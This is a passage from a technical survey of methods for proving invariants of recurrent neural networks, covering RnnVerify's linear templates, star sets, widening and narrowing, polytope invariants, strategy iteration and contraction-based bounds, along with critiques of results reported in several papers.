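When each layer has a single memory unit, the algorithm works forward from the input, proving a bound for the first layer and assuming that bound when it checks the second. It begins with very loose slopes and tries to prove the property. If that fails, it halves the search range for each layer in turn and tries again, until it finds a proof or the ranges can't shrink any further. A loose bound on an early layer loosens the bounds on every later layer, so the early bounds matter most.

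Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a second unit, g, that adds up the values of the first, so that g′ = g + h′. The horizon is five steps and the output must stay below 60. They derive the bound g ≤ 9(t − 1) by summing over all the steps. Since h′ is at most 3t, g′ is at most 3 + 6 + … + 3t, which is no more than 9t for t up to 5.

That bound is true, but it isn't inductive. At step 4 the template allows h = 9 and g = 27, and an input of 3 then gives h′ = 12 and g′ = 39, which exceeds the bound of 36. In the network itself, g is at most 18 at that point. Passing the check at step t requires a slope of at least 3t for g, so five steps require a slope of 15. That slope allows g′ to reach 75 at step 5, where its real maximum is 45. Even a check that stops at step 4 needs a slope of 12, which allows g′ to reach 63 at step 5. If the output copies g′, the linear template therefore cannot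 prove this example's property.

### Several units in one layer

Units in the same layer feed into each other, so the proof of each bound uses the others. The example Jacoby and colleagues give has two units and a horizon of three steps:

h₁′ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − x)

h₂′ = max(0, h₂ − h₁ + x)

The inputs again lie between −3 and 3, and both lower slopes are 0. Suppose the upper slopes are 8 for h₁ and 0 for h₂. The bound on h₁ passes, because 8(t − 1) + 3 is less than 8t. The bound on h₂ fails, because an input of 3 raises h₂ to 3 in the first step. Raising the upper slope for h₂ fixes this but weakens an assumption used in the proof for h₁.

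Jacoby and colleagues raise the second slope to 2 and conclude that the bound on h₁ no longer holds. Their arithmetic is slightly off, because with a slope of 2, h₁′ is at most 10t − 7, which stays below 8t through step 3. A slope of 2 is also too small for h₂. The conflict they describe appears when the second slope is 3, the smallest that works for h₂. h₁′ can then be 25 at step 3, where the template allows 24, so the first slope has to rise from 8 to 9. With slopes of 9 and 3, the template allows h₁′ to be 27 after three steps, although its real maximum is 9.

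RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer linear program to find all the slopes of a layer at once. The slopes are now the unknowns, so if t were also a variable, the program would contain products of unknowns, which a linear program can't have. Instead, it has a separate set of constraints for each step, with t replaced by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to the horizon. The solver either returns slopes that satisfy all the constraints or reports that none exist. To get tight bounds, Jacoby and colleagues suggest minimising the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower ones.

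The slopes depend on each other, but tightening one never requires loosening another. If two sets of slopes both pass the induction check, taking the tighter slope for each bound gives the overlap of their two boxes. A step from the overlap lands in both boxes, so the overlap also passes. Therefore, if any slopes work for a given horizon, one set gives the tightest bounds for every unit, and an exact minimisation finds it.

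This limits RnnVerify's refinement step. When the property query fails, the tool runs the program again with extra constraints that tighten the slopes slightly. If the first solution was already optimal, no tighter slopes exist, so the second run must fail and a different template is needed.

The authors also describe a search that avoids integer programming by changing one slope at a time. Each change took less computation, but in their experiments the search usually needed more rounds to find a suitable invariant.

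### Where the horizon remains

The snapshot network stays the same size however long the sequence is, but the method still depends on the horizon. The query limits t to the range from 1 to the maximum time, so a proof for 20 steps doesn't cover step 21. Without that limit, a bound with a positive upper slope would eventually exceed any fixed threshold.

The integer program also encodes every step up to the maximum. This is much easier than unrolling because each program covers one layer instead of the whole network, and Jacoby and colleagues report that it was never the bottleneck. For very long horizons, they suggest encoding only some of the steps and using the induction query to detect any mistakes.

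For an ordinary ReLU layer with fixed input ranges, the inequalities only need to be checked at the first and last steps. Once the slopes are fixed, both sides of each inequality change at a constant rate as t increases, so an inequality that holds at both ends also holds in between. The horizon still affects which slopes work. In the two-unit example, the slope for h₁ must be at least three times the horizon, so at least 9 for three steps and 60 for twenty.

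### The 2020 experiment

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each. Each had 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers, five memoryless layers of 32 neurons each, and 20 outputs, one per speaker. Only two to eight neurons had memory units, so the invariants had few values to bound.

The researchers picked 25 random input vectors, each constant over time apart from changes of up to 0.01, and combined every network and input with each horizon from 2 to 20, for a total of 2,850 queries. Each query checked whether the speaker with the second-highest score at the last step could overtake the speaker with the highest. A proof therefore doesn't rule out a win by a third speaker.

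RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the queries, or 67%. The other 931 were inconclusive. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs it proved robust at each of four horizons, and the total over all 19 horizons.

| Memory units per recurrent layer | Horizon 2 | Horizon 5 | Horizon 10 | Horizon 20 | Total of 475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
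| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

The results were worst for the network with eight units in one layer. RnnVerify proved all 25 inputs at horizon 2, five at horizon 3, and two at every horizon after that.

The median query took 5.39 seconds and the slowest took 5,701 seconds, or about 95 minutes. Query time didn't always increase with the horizon. On the network with layers of four and two units, the average time was 240 seconds at horizon 10 and 16 seconds at horizon 12.

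To compare RnnVerify with the unrolling tool RNSVerify, the researchers trained a smaller network with one hidden layer, because RNSVerify couldn't handle the larger ones. Both tools reported every query as proved for horizons up to 20. The 180-step query that took RnnVerify 2.5 seconds was also on this network, and in 2020 that was a large speedup over unrolling.

### Why the bounds become loose

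Jacoby and colleagues attribute the drop at longer horizons to their bounds, which keep growing with time while the neurons' values usually don't. The gap becomes large, for example, for the halving neuron, h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x) with inputs between −3 and 3.

The first step can raise h from 0 to 3, so the upper slope must be at least 3. A slope of 3 is also enough, because 0.5·3(t − 1) + 3 is at most 3t when t is at least 1. The best linear bound is therefore 3(t − 1), which is 57 at step 20. The fixed interval from 0 to 6 proves that the true value always stays below 6.

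Suppose we want to prove that the output h′ stays below 10. The linear bound on h′ is 1.5(t − 1) + 3, which is 9 at step 5 and 10.5 at step 6. The template therefore proves the property only for the first five steps, although the property holds at every step.

The gap is more striking in a robustness query like those in the experiment. Suppose the input is 3 at every step, perturbed by up to 0.01. At the start of step 20, the neuron's true value lies between about 5.98 and 6.02, but the tightest linear bounds that pass the induction check for a horizon of 20 allow values from about 5.4 to 57.2. Shrinking the perturbation barely tightens the bounds, because nearly all of the slack comes from using straight lines to bound a value that rises quickly and then levels off.

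The template suits units that accumulate their inputs. For h′ = max(0, h + x), the bound 3(t − 1) is exact, because h equals it at every step when every input is 3.

### A later test on the same networks

In 2023, Tran and colleagues ran their star-set method, which propagates polyhedra from step to step, on the same six networks and 25 inputs. Their query was stricter because it required that no other speaker could win. The table compares the number of inputs proved robust at horizon 20. The last column is for the coarser setting with estimated ranges.

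| Memory units per recurrent layer | RnnVerify | Star sets | Star sets, coarser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| 4 and 2 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 21 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 | 17 | 9 |

Star sets did better than RnnVerify on the four networks with larger layers. On the eight-unit network, they proved 17 inputs robust, so at least 15 of the 23 properties that RnnVerify left undecided were true. Star sets can prove more because they record how the units vary together, whereas RnnVerify bounds each unit separately and its bounds grow with time.

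Which method was faster depended on the network. On the network with one layer of four units, star sets took 0.13 seconds on average at horizon 20, while RnnVerify took 151 seconds. On the network with two layers of four units, star sets took 509 seconds and RnnVerify took under three, but RnnVerify proved far fewer inputs robust.

Tran and colleagues report that, of the 2,850 queries, star sets proved 2,463 and the coarser setting proved 1,978. They put RnnVerify's total at 2,191, but the figures in their tables add up to 1,918, almost exactly what Jacoby and colleagues had reported. If RnnVerify's total is 1,918, star sets proved about 28% more queries than RnnVerify, rather than the 12.5% Tran and colleagues claim, and the coarser setting proved slightly more than RnnVerify rather than fewer.

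The two networks where RnnVerify appears to do better raise a more serious problem. RnnVerify reported all 25 inputs robust on the small network from the comparison with RNSVerify, but the exact star-set method found counterexamples for 12 of them at horizon 20.

The different queries could explain some or all of this disagreement. If the speaker in third place can overtake the winner, the network fails the stricter test but may still pass the one RnnVerify ran. Tran and colleagues don't report whether the runner-up wins in any of their counterexamples. But they found that RnnVerify reported all 25 inputs as robust even when they raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1. It would be surprising if the runner-up could never overtake the winner under such a large change, particularly since bounds this loose make robustness harder to prove. A fault in the implementation seems more likely, though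 nobody has identified one.

Such a fault would affect the results but not the induction argument. The two networks with layers of two units account for 950 of RnnVerify's 1,919 proofs, and these would be worth confirming independently before anyone relies on them. Jacoby and colleagues attribute a few irregular entries in their results to numerical instability in the solvers.

### Richer templates and gated networks

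A simple extension adds a constant c to the line, making the upper bound c + a(t − 1). For the halving neuron, this bound passes the induction check whenever a is at least 3 − c/2 and neither c nor a is negative. Valid choices include c = 6 and a = 0, which gives the fixed bound of 6, and c = 0 and a = 3, which gives the original bound.

With two numbers per bound, however, no single choice is best at every step. The original line is tighter before step 3, and the fixed bound is tighter after it. A tool would have to choose between them according to the property being verified, or use both. Using both adds little work here, since each is a linear constraint that existing solvers accept.

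Jacoby and colleagues left more expressive invariants to future work, and later research mostly used other approaches. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) uses polytopes, which can express relations between units. Hosseini and colleagues drop the step number from the invariant, so their proofs can cover an unlimited horizon.

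RnnVerify's template appears to have no published version for LSTMs or GRUs. A crude version is easy to write for an LSTM's cell state. At each step, the forget gate multiplies the old cell state by a factor between 0 and 1, and the network then adds a number between −1 and 1. The cell state therefore moves away from zero by less than 1 per step, so slopes of −1 and 1 pass the induction check for any weights. At step 20, these bounds allow values from −19 to 19, a range too wide for most purposes.

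Work on gated networks has mostly followed the sequence step by step. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies star sets to LSTMs. Lin and Hong tried their splitting method on small LSTMs that read handwritten digits in at most seven steps. With eight hidden units and two steps, splitting proved 38 of the 49 cases that had failed without it. With seven steps it proved only 15 of 50, because each extra step added gates to approximate while the number of splits stayed limited. Lin and Hong leave GRUs to future work. The definitions of Hosseini and colleagues cover LSTMs if linear pieces approximate the gates, but their experiments with memory use only ordinary recurrent networks.

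## Computing invariants by repeated set propagation

RnnVerify's bounds keep rising linearly even when a neuron's state levels off. A fixed set of states avoids this, and a verifier can build one by running the network on sets of states. It starts with the initial state, computes every state that one step can produce, adds them to the set, and repeats until a step adds nothing new. The final set contains the initial state and no step leads outside it, so it is an inductive invariant.

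The procedure comes from abstract interpretation, a framework for analysing programs that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s. Unlike propagation up to a horizon, which replaces each set with the next one, the procedure keeps the earlier states, so it can detect that no new ones will ever appear.

A computer needs a finite description of each set, so the analyst first picks a family of shapes, such as boxes. Because the union of two boxes usually isn't a box, the verifier takes the smallest box that contains both. This operation is called a join, and it can add states that the network never reaches.

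### Four rounds on the halving neuron

For the halving neuron, h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x) with inputs between −3 and 3, the first round produces states from 0 to 3. The next three rounds raise the upper bound to 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625.

After n rounds the upper bound is 6(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which is always below 6, so every round raises it and the procedure never stops. Stopping early doesn't help, because no interval with an upper bound below 6 is inductive.

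Even getting close to the limit can take many rounds. The halving neuron comes within 1% of its limit in seven rounds. If it kept 99% of its old state instead of half, the limit would be 300, and coming within 1% would take 459 rounds.

### Widening and narrowing

The usual remedy is a widening operator, which after a few rounds pushes outward any bounds that are still growing, often to infinity. This forces the procedure to stop, usually at a set that is much too large. A second phase, narrowing, then applies the network's step to that set. If every step from a set stays inside it, the same is true of its image, so the image together with the starting states is another invariant that is no larger. The verifier can repeat this any number of times and stop at any point.

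*Invariant Generation through Strategy Iteration in Succinctly Represented Control Flow Graphs* (Gawlitza and Monniaux, 2012) illustrates both phases with a short program. A whole number i starts at 0, and a loop adds 2 as long as i is below 10. The first rounds give the intervals 0 to 0, 0 to 2 and 0 to 4, and widening then jumps to "0 or more". One narrowing step reduces this to the interval from 0 to 11, because the loop only adds 2 to numbers up to 9. The true maximum is 10, but the interval from 0 to 10 isn't inductive because it contains 9, which leads to 11.

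The same method fails on the halving neuron. Widening again gives "0 or more", but half of infinity plus 3 is still infinity, so narrowing leaves the upper bound infinite. The program's test "below 10" limits how far a step can go, but a ReLU has no upper limit. A tanh unit's output stays between −1 and 1, so a single narrowing step reduces an infinite range to that one.

Widening to the next number on a prepared list is safer for ReLU units. With the list 1, 10, 100, the halving neuron's upper bound jumps from 4.5 to 10. The interval from 0 to 10 is inductive, and narrowing then lowers its upper end to 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25. Narrowing never reaches 6 either, but every interval it produces is a valid invariant. Gawlitza and Monniaux regard such lists as brittle because a more complex program may need a threshold that is missing from the list.

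Narrowing can easily fail to tighten a bound. If the loop may skip its body on any pass, i can keep its current value, so a step from "0 or more" gives back "0 or more" and narrowing removes nothing. Gated networks come close to this case by design. A GRU mixes its old state with a new candidate, and it would keep the old state unchanged if its gate reached one extreme value. The gate never quite reaches that value, but a loose relaxation may include it, and narrowing then has no effect on that unit.

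### Boxes, zonotopes and polytopes

Boxes need the least computation. A box over n hidden units is stored as 2n numbers, and both joining two boxes and testing whether one lies inside the other take only pairwise comparisons of these numbers. But a box can't represent relations between units, and for some networks no box is an adequate invariant.

One example, adapted from Gawlitza and Monniaux, is a two-dimensional state that starts at (1, 0) and turns by 45 degrees at every step. It stays on a circle of radius 1, so both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The box with those limits isn't inductive, because its corner (1, 1) moves to (1.41, 0), which is outside the box. Enlarging the box moves both points out by the same factor, so every larger box fails too. A regular octagon around the circle is inductive because a 45-degree turn maps it onto itself. Describing it takes only two more directions,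 the sum and the difference of the coordinates.

A zonotope can have slanted sides like these. It consists of a centre and a list of direction vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. Multiplying it by a weight matrix is exact and takes little computation, as with star sets. Each ReLU that may be on or off adds another direction to cover the approximation error, so the list grows with every step unless the tool merges some directions and loses precision. Finding an invariant also requires joins and inclusion tests, which are difficult with zonotopes. Two zonotopes often have no single smallest zonotope containing both, and deciding whether one lies inside another is computationally hard in general.

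Hybrid zonotopes restrict some coefficients to exactly −1 or 1, so a single one can represent many separate pieces, such as those that ReLUs create. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies them to recurrent networks in a control loop.

Polytopes, which are bounded sets with flat faces, are the most precise of the three. A program can store a polytope as a list of faces or as a list of corners. Testing whether a point lies inside is easy with faces, while applying a matrix and computing a join are easier with corners, so tools convert between the two. This conversion makes polytopes slow to compute with, because one list can be exponentially longer than the other. A box over n units has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, and other shapes have few corners and exponentially many faces. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks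 using Face Lattices* (2020) stores the full pattern of how faces, edges and corners meet, but according to its conclusion, this structure also becomes complicated in high dimensions.

### Polytope invariants for a decision-making network

Zhang and colleagues used polytopes on networks that neuroscientists study as models of decision-making. In the original experiment, a person or animal watches randomly moving dots that drift left or right overall, then looks in the direction of the drift. The network receives a noisy number representing the motion and a second input that switches from 0 to 1 when it is time to answer. Its output should move to +1 or −1.

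The network has only seven hidden units but runs for 110 steps: 10 before the dots appear, 50 with the dots and 50 for the answer. The inputs in the first 10 steps are constant, so the tool can calculate those steps in advance. Within each later phase, the allowed inputs are the same at every step, as a fixed invariant requires, so the tool looks for a separate invariant in each phase.

To compute one step exactly, the tool splits each polytope according to which ReLUs are active, much as the exact star-set method does. A mixed-integer solver finds which combinations of active ReLUs can occur. The tool then maps the corners of each piece through the network and rebuilds its faces.

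Invariants limit the growth in the number of pieces. The tool takes a polytope P and computes its image after one step. If the image lies inside P, P is an invariant. Otherwise, the tool enlarges P to include the image and tries again. If P becomes an invariant before it reaches the unsafe region, the tool can discard it, because no state reachable from P within that phase is unsafe. If P reaches the unsafe region first, the tool returns to the exact image of the original polytope and tries each of its pieces at the next step.

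The tightest way to enlarge P is to take the smallest convex shape containing P and its image, but this is slow to compute and the sets may never stop growing. The standard widening for polytopes guarantees that the process stops, but it may be too coarse because each use removes a face or adds a dimension. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the directions of P's faces and push each face outward just far enough to include every corner of the image. They then trim the result to fit within the smallest box around all the corners. This avoids most of the computation but doesn't guarantee that the process stops. On the halving neuron, it would push the upper bound through 3, 4.5 and 5.25, as the plain procedure does.

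The first property was that the network answers correctly whenever all the evidence points one way and its strength lies in a given range. The researchers tested 30 ranges with a limit of 100 minutes each, and compared three versions of their tool with star sets. The refinement version merges polytopes when there are many of them and separates them again if a proof fails. The table counts the ranges for which each method either proved the property or found a violation.

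| Ranges | Polytopes only | Polytopes with refinement | Polytopes with invariants | Star sets, exact | Star sets, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (19) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Hard, positive evidence (8) | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Hard, negative evidence (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All (30) | 23 | 26 | 27 | 19 | 25 |

Zhang and colleagues report a total of 25 for refinement, but their rows add up to 26. The property failed in three ranges, all with the weakest positive evidence, and held in the rest.

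On the hard positive ranges, there were too many polytopes, and invariants helped by removing safe ones early. This cut the average time from 3,105 seconds to 1,134, counting each timeout as 6,000. On the hard negative ranges, the polytopes became too complicated, with about 100,000 faces within the first 15 steps. Star sets took half a second on average there because they don't list the faces of the set in the original space. They lose this advantage when a tool looks for invariants, because the star-set tool in the comparison converts two star sets to ordinary polytopes before testing whether one contains the other.

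Combining refinement with invariants often made the results worse, because the merged polytopes were already larger than necessary and an invariant built around one was more likely to reach the unsafe region.

The second property concerned whether a single strong pulse in the wrong direction could change the decision. Invariants settled 23 of 48 cases, averaging 804 seconds per settled case, and exact star sets settled 29, averaging 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also report that each method settled four cases that the other didn't. This is inconsistent with these totals, because the number of cases settled by both methods would be 19 by one count and 25 by the other.

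### Growing outward and shrinking inward

Hosseini and colleagues search from two directions at once. One search starts from the initial states and grows outward, as above, but with exact sets and no joins. At each depth t, it computes the states reachable in exactly t steps and checks whether the union of the sets from earlier depths already contains them. If it does, that union is the smallest possible invariant, which Hosseini and colleagues call the minimal invariant.

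On their small network with the state z, which never leaves 0, the search closes at depth 1, whereas interval bounds would keep growing. But exact computation doesn't help with the halving neuron, because its true reachable set grows at every step.

The other search starts from the whole state space and shrinks it. Any state after t steps lies in the image of the whole space under t steps, so the verifier computes these images until one is safe. For the halving neuron, suppose the state space is the interval from 0 to 100 and the property is that h stays below 10. The upper bound falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.9 and then 8.9, which completes the proof in five steps. Narrowing does the same calculation but starts from the result of widening instead of the whole state space.

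As the set shrinks, it may stop containing the initial state. For example, if the inputs lie between 1 and 3, the first image runs from 1 to 53 and excludes the initial state, 0. Hosseini and colleagues therefore add the states reachable in the first few steps and check that those are safe too. They call the result a maximal invariant, but larger invariants usually exist. The name refers to where the search begins.

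Shrinking the set requires an update that pulls states inward and a bounded state space. The accumulating neuron, h′ = max(0, h + x), has neither, so every image is the set h ≥ 0 and the search makes no progress.

The number of steps each search needs depends on when the outward sets close or the inward ones become safe. Hosseini and colleagues use their recursive encoding for the exact sets, so the amount of computation rises with depth, as it did in the Lunar Lander tests. Until a search succeeds, its computation grows much as it would in a proof for a limited horizon.

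### The Cart Pole results

Hosseini and colleagues tested the two searches on Cart Pole, a standard control task. An upright pole is hinged to a cart, and the controller receives the cart's position and the pole's angle and pushes the cart left or right. The property to verify was that the angle never exceeds a limit ε and the cart never moves more than 1 unit from the centre, however long the system runs.

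They trained three controllers and limited each query to a depth of 9 and 10,000 seconds. Interval bounds settled none of the queries, so every result comes from the exact encoding. The table gives the outcome, the time and the depth at which the algorithm stopped.

| Recurrent layers | ε = 4.5° | ε = 6° | ε = 9° | ε = 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 16 units | Violated, 2.7 s, depth 2 | Violated, 2.3 s, depth 1 | Violated, 2.0 s, depth 1 | Violated, 2.3 s, depth 1 |
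| One of 32 units | Proved (minimal), 41.3 s, depth 3 | Unknown, timeout at depth 9 | No invariant marked, 7,571 s, depth 8 | Unknown, timeout at depth 9 |
| Two of 16 units | Proved (maximal), 9.8 s, depth 1 | Proved (maximal), 5.3 s, depth 1 | Proved (maximal), 9.3 s, depth 1 | Proved (minimal), 11.7 s, depth 2 |

Proofs that hold for unlimited time, found in under a minute, are a striking result for recurrent controllers of this size, but several entries are inconsistent with each other. A pole that never tilts beyond 4.5° also never tilts beyond 6°, 9° or 18°, so the 32-unit controller's first proof would also prove the other limits in its row. The algorithm should have found those proofs too, because its test for whether the reachable sets have closed doesn't involve ε. If the sets close at depth 3 for one limit, they close at depth 3 for all of them. If the search was still running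 at depth 9, the sets must not have closed at depth 3. A violation at 9° would contradict the proof at 4.5°.

The other rows have similar problems. The 16-unit controller breaks the 6° limit after one step but the stricter 4.5° limit only after two. For the two-layer controller, a maximal invariant at depth 1 means the whole state space is safe, or at best that every state is safe after one step. But the state space as defined includes carts 4.8 units from the centre, and a stationary cart there would not be within 1 unit of the centre one step later.

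Hosseini and colleagues may have used different starting states or a smaller state space in some runs, or the table may contain errors. These possibilities don't affect the argument that a closed set proves the property, but they mean the table isn't yet good evidence that these controllers are safe.

The proofs also use simplified equations of motion, in which Hosseini and colleagues replace sines and cosines with piecewise linear functions that the solver can handle. As with rounding errors, a proof extends to the original equations only if the invariant has enough margin to absorb the difference.

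### Solving for the smallest invariant

Repeated propagation never reaches the halving neuron's bound of 6, although one line of algebra gives it. Strategy iteration is an algorithm for doing this kind of algebra.

The user fixes the directions of the polyhedron's faces in advance, and the algorithm finds only their positions. Boxes and the octagon around the rotating state are examples of such polyhedra. For any given directions, there is a smallest inductive polyhedron, which lies inside all the others. If it is too large to prove the property, no invariant with those face directions can prove it. A failed search with widening doesn't show this, because the jump may simply have been too large.

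A ReLU step consists of several linear pieces, one for each possible combination of active and inactive units. The position of each face is the largest value that the starting state or any of the pieces requires. A strategy assigns to each face one of these candidates, and the algorithm then alternates between two tasks:

1. Solve the equations for the current strategy exactly, using linear programming.
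2. Ask a solver whether some other piece would push a state past one of the faces. If so, switch that face to the new piece.

For the halving neuron's upper bound, the first strategy uses the starting state, which gives u = 0. A step with the input 3 then leads to 3, so the algorithm switches to the active piece of the ReLU and solves u = 0.5u + 3, which gives u = 6. No step from the interval [0, 6] leads outside it, so the algorithm stops after two strategies, without widening. For the accumulating neuron, the equation would be u = u + 3, which has no finite solution, and the algorithm would correctly report that no finite upper bound exists.

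The question in the second task is an induction query. The solver's answer is a counterexample to induction, and the ReLUs active in it identify the piece to switch to. So a tool that can check a proposed invariant already has much of what is needed to compute the smallest one.

There are finitely many strategies, and the algorithm never returns to one it has left, as *Speeding Up Logico-Numerical Strategy Iteration (extended version)* (2014) explains for programs that mix numbers with true-or-false variables. It therefore always ends, in the worst case after exponentially many strategies, but Gawlitza and Monniaux conjecture that it usually ends quickly. Their version uses the solver to find each piece when it is needed, instead of writing them all out in advance. Unlike narrowing, strategy iteration approaches the invariant from below, so stopping early gives a set that some step can still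 leave.

Treating the whole step at once also avoids unnecessary joins. In one of their examples, a program sets y to the absolute value of x and, if y is at least 1, divides by x. An ordinary analysis with polyhedra joins the cases y = x and y = −x after the first command. The joined shape includes the point x = 0, y = 1, so the analysis can't rule out a division by zero. A tool loses precision in the same way on a network when it merges the pieces of each ReLU layer before analyzing the next.

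Gawlitza and Monniaux developed their algorithm for programs, and none of the recurrent-network tools described so far uses it. Mathematically, it can handle ReLU networks, since it accepts any step that linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" can describe, including steps with inputs chosen by an adversary. Networks with tanh units or gates would first need a relaxation. The more likely obstacles are size and the choice of directions. A box around 64 units has 128 faces, and the bound on each face could come from any of up to 2⁶⁴ pieces. Boxes may also be too crude, and Gawlitza and Monniaux leave the search for better directions to others.

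### Equilibrium networks

Strategy iteration solves an equation for the bounds of a set, and an equilibrium network solves a similar one for its state. The network applies the same kind of update as a recurrent network, but with one fixed input, and its output depends only on the state that the update leaves unchanged.

Verifying an equilibrium network is easier in one respect. Only the final state matters, so a verifier can discard earlier sets as it goes instead of joining them. For example, under the update h′ = ReLU(−0.5h + x) with x fixed at 3, a state that starts at 0 moves to 3, then 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, and settles at 2, which is the equilibrium network's output. For a recurrent network with the same update, a claim that the state never exceeds 2.5 is false, because the state passes through 3.

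The difference grows when the input can change. If x may vary between −3 and 3, an input of −3 sends the settled state from 2 back to 0, and an input of 3 then sends it to 3 again. This can happen at any time, so waiting for the network to settle doesn't rule out a state of 3, and an invariant has to include it.

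## Invariants from contraction, gating and quadratic functions

Under the update h′ = ReLU(−0.5h + x), one step at least halves the distance between any two states that receive the same input. That alone is enough to derive an invariant without search or repeated propagation. Control theorists have many arguments of this kind because they have long had to prove that systems with feedback stay within limits.

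### A ball from two numbers

A network is contracting if, whenever two states receive the same input, one step multiplies the distance between them by at most a fixed factor r below 1. For a chosen centre c, let d be the farthest that one step can move the state from c.

Now take any state h within distance R of c. After one step, h is within rR of the point where c would have gone with the same input, and that point is within d of c. The new state is therefore within rR + d of c. It lies inside the original ball whenever rR + d ≤ R, which means

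R ≥ d/(1 − r).

Any such ball is an invariant as long as it contains the starting state. For the halving neuron, h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x) with inputs between −3 and 3, the centre 0 gives r = 0.5 and d = 3, so R is 6. Repeated propagation approaches this exact bound but never reaches it. With −0.5 in place of 0.5, the formula still gives 6, although that neuron never exceeds 3, because the formula uses only distances and can't account for the negative feedback.

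Contraction is particularly useful for robustness queries. Suppose one copy of the network reads a recording and another reads a perturbed version, and the perturbation can move the state by at most δ in one step. If the two states are a distance g apart, they are at most rg + δ apart after the next step. By the same algebra, they are never more than δ/(1 − r) apart.

If the halving neuron receives an input of 3 perturbed by up to 0.01, the gap between the two runs never exceeds 0.02. For the same query, RnnVerify's linear template allowed values from about 5.4 to 57.2 at step 20. The recording can also change from step to step, since the argument bounds the gap and not the states.

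### A rotation that defeats boxes

Whether a network contracts depends on how one measures distance. Consider two hidden units with

h′ = tanh(Wh + x),

where W rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 0.9 of its length. Each input coordinate lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and the state starts at 0. Every entry of W is 0.636 or −0.636, which is 0.9 times the cosine of 45 degrees.

Try a box in which both coordinates lie between −b and b. The worst corner makes the two products in a row of W add up, so a new coordinate can reach tanh(1.273b + 0.01). The box is an invariant exactly when

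tanh(1.273b + 0.01) ≤ b.

For small b, tanh hardly changes its argument, so the left side is larger and the check fails. The box becomes an invariant only once b reaches about 0.74, where tanh flattens enough to offset the factor 1.273. Making the box wider in one direction than the other doesn't help, because both new coordinates have the same bound, which depends only on the sum of the two widths.

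If the state is in a disc of radius R centred at zero, multiplying it by W gives a vector of Euclidean length at most 0.9R. The input adds a vector of length at most 0.01 × √2, or about 0.0141. Applying tanh moves each coordinate towards zero, so it can't lengthen the vector. This gives r = 0.9 and d ≈ 0.0141, so the disc of radius 0.0141/0.1 ≈ 0.14 is an invariant.

The disc therefore proves that no coordinate exceeds 0.15, which no box can prove. This bound is close to the best possible. Without the tanh, an input from k steps ago can contribute at most 0.01 × 0.9ᵏ to a coordinate if k is even and √2 times that if k is odd, and these contributions add up to about 0.12.

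### Ellipsoids and slope bounds

Ordinary distance can fail too. Take

h₁′ = tanh(0.5h₁ + 2h₂ + x₁)

h₂′ = tanh(0.5h₂ + x₂)

Two states that differ by 0.01 in h₂ can differ by nearly 0.02 in h₁ one step later, so the distance between them can grow. This growth is temporary because h₂ halves at every step. If differences in h₂ count ten times as much as differences in h₁, each step multiplies the distance by at most 0.61. A ball in this weighted distance looks like an ellipse, ten times as long in the h₁ direction as in the h₂ direction.

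With inputs up to 0.01, the formula gives an ellipse that allows h₁ up to 0.26 and h₂ up to 0.026. A box is tighter for this network, since h₂ can't exceed 0.02 and h₁ therefore can't exceed 0.1. The better shape depends on the weights, but a verifier can also use both, because the overlap of two invariants is an invariant.

A symmetric matrix P is called positive definite if hᵀPh is positive for every nonzero h, and hᵀPh then defines a squared length for h. The states whose squared length is below a given limit form an ellipsoid. Control theorists call a function that decreases along every run a Lyapunov function, and they usually try quadratic functions of this form first.

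If the ellipsoid's axes line up with the hidden units, tanh and ReLU can't push a point out of it. They can if it is tilted. A long, thin ellipse that slopes downwards may contain (1, −1) but not (1, 0), which is where a ReLU sends that point. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, handle this with a bound on the slope of the activation. Both ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1. If the input to a unit changes by Δv, its output therefore changes by some Δw between 0 and Δv, which implies

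Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

For h′ = tanh(Wh + x), let Δh be the difference between two states that receive the same input. Then Δv = WΔh, and Δw is the difference one step later. The network contracts if ΔhᵀPΔh is always larger than ΔwᵀPΔw. Since the slope inequality holds for each unit, we can multiply it by any positive number λ, collect these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, and require

ΔhᵀPΔh − ΔwᵀPΔw − 2ΔwᵀΛ(WΔh − Δw) > 0

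for all Δh and Δw that aren't both zero. For differences the network can actually produce, the last term subtracts something that is zero or positive. If the whole expression is still positive, the first two terms alone must be positive, which is what we wanted to prove.

The new requirement, which no longer involves tanh, is that the block matrix with rows (P, −WᵀΛ) and (−ΛW, 2Λ − P) is positive definite. For fixed weights, the unknowns P and Λ appear only linearly, so the problem is convex, and a solver for such matrix inequalities can find suitable P and Λ or report that none exist. Replacing the first P in the matrix with r²P tests for a particular rate r. For the rotating network, setting P and Λ to the identity works, since the eigenvalues of the matrix are then 0.1 and 1.9.

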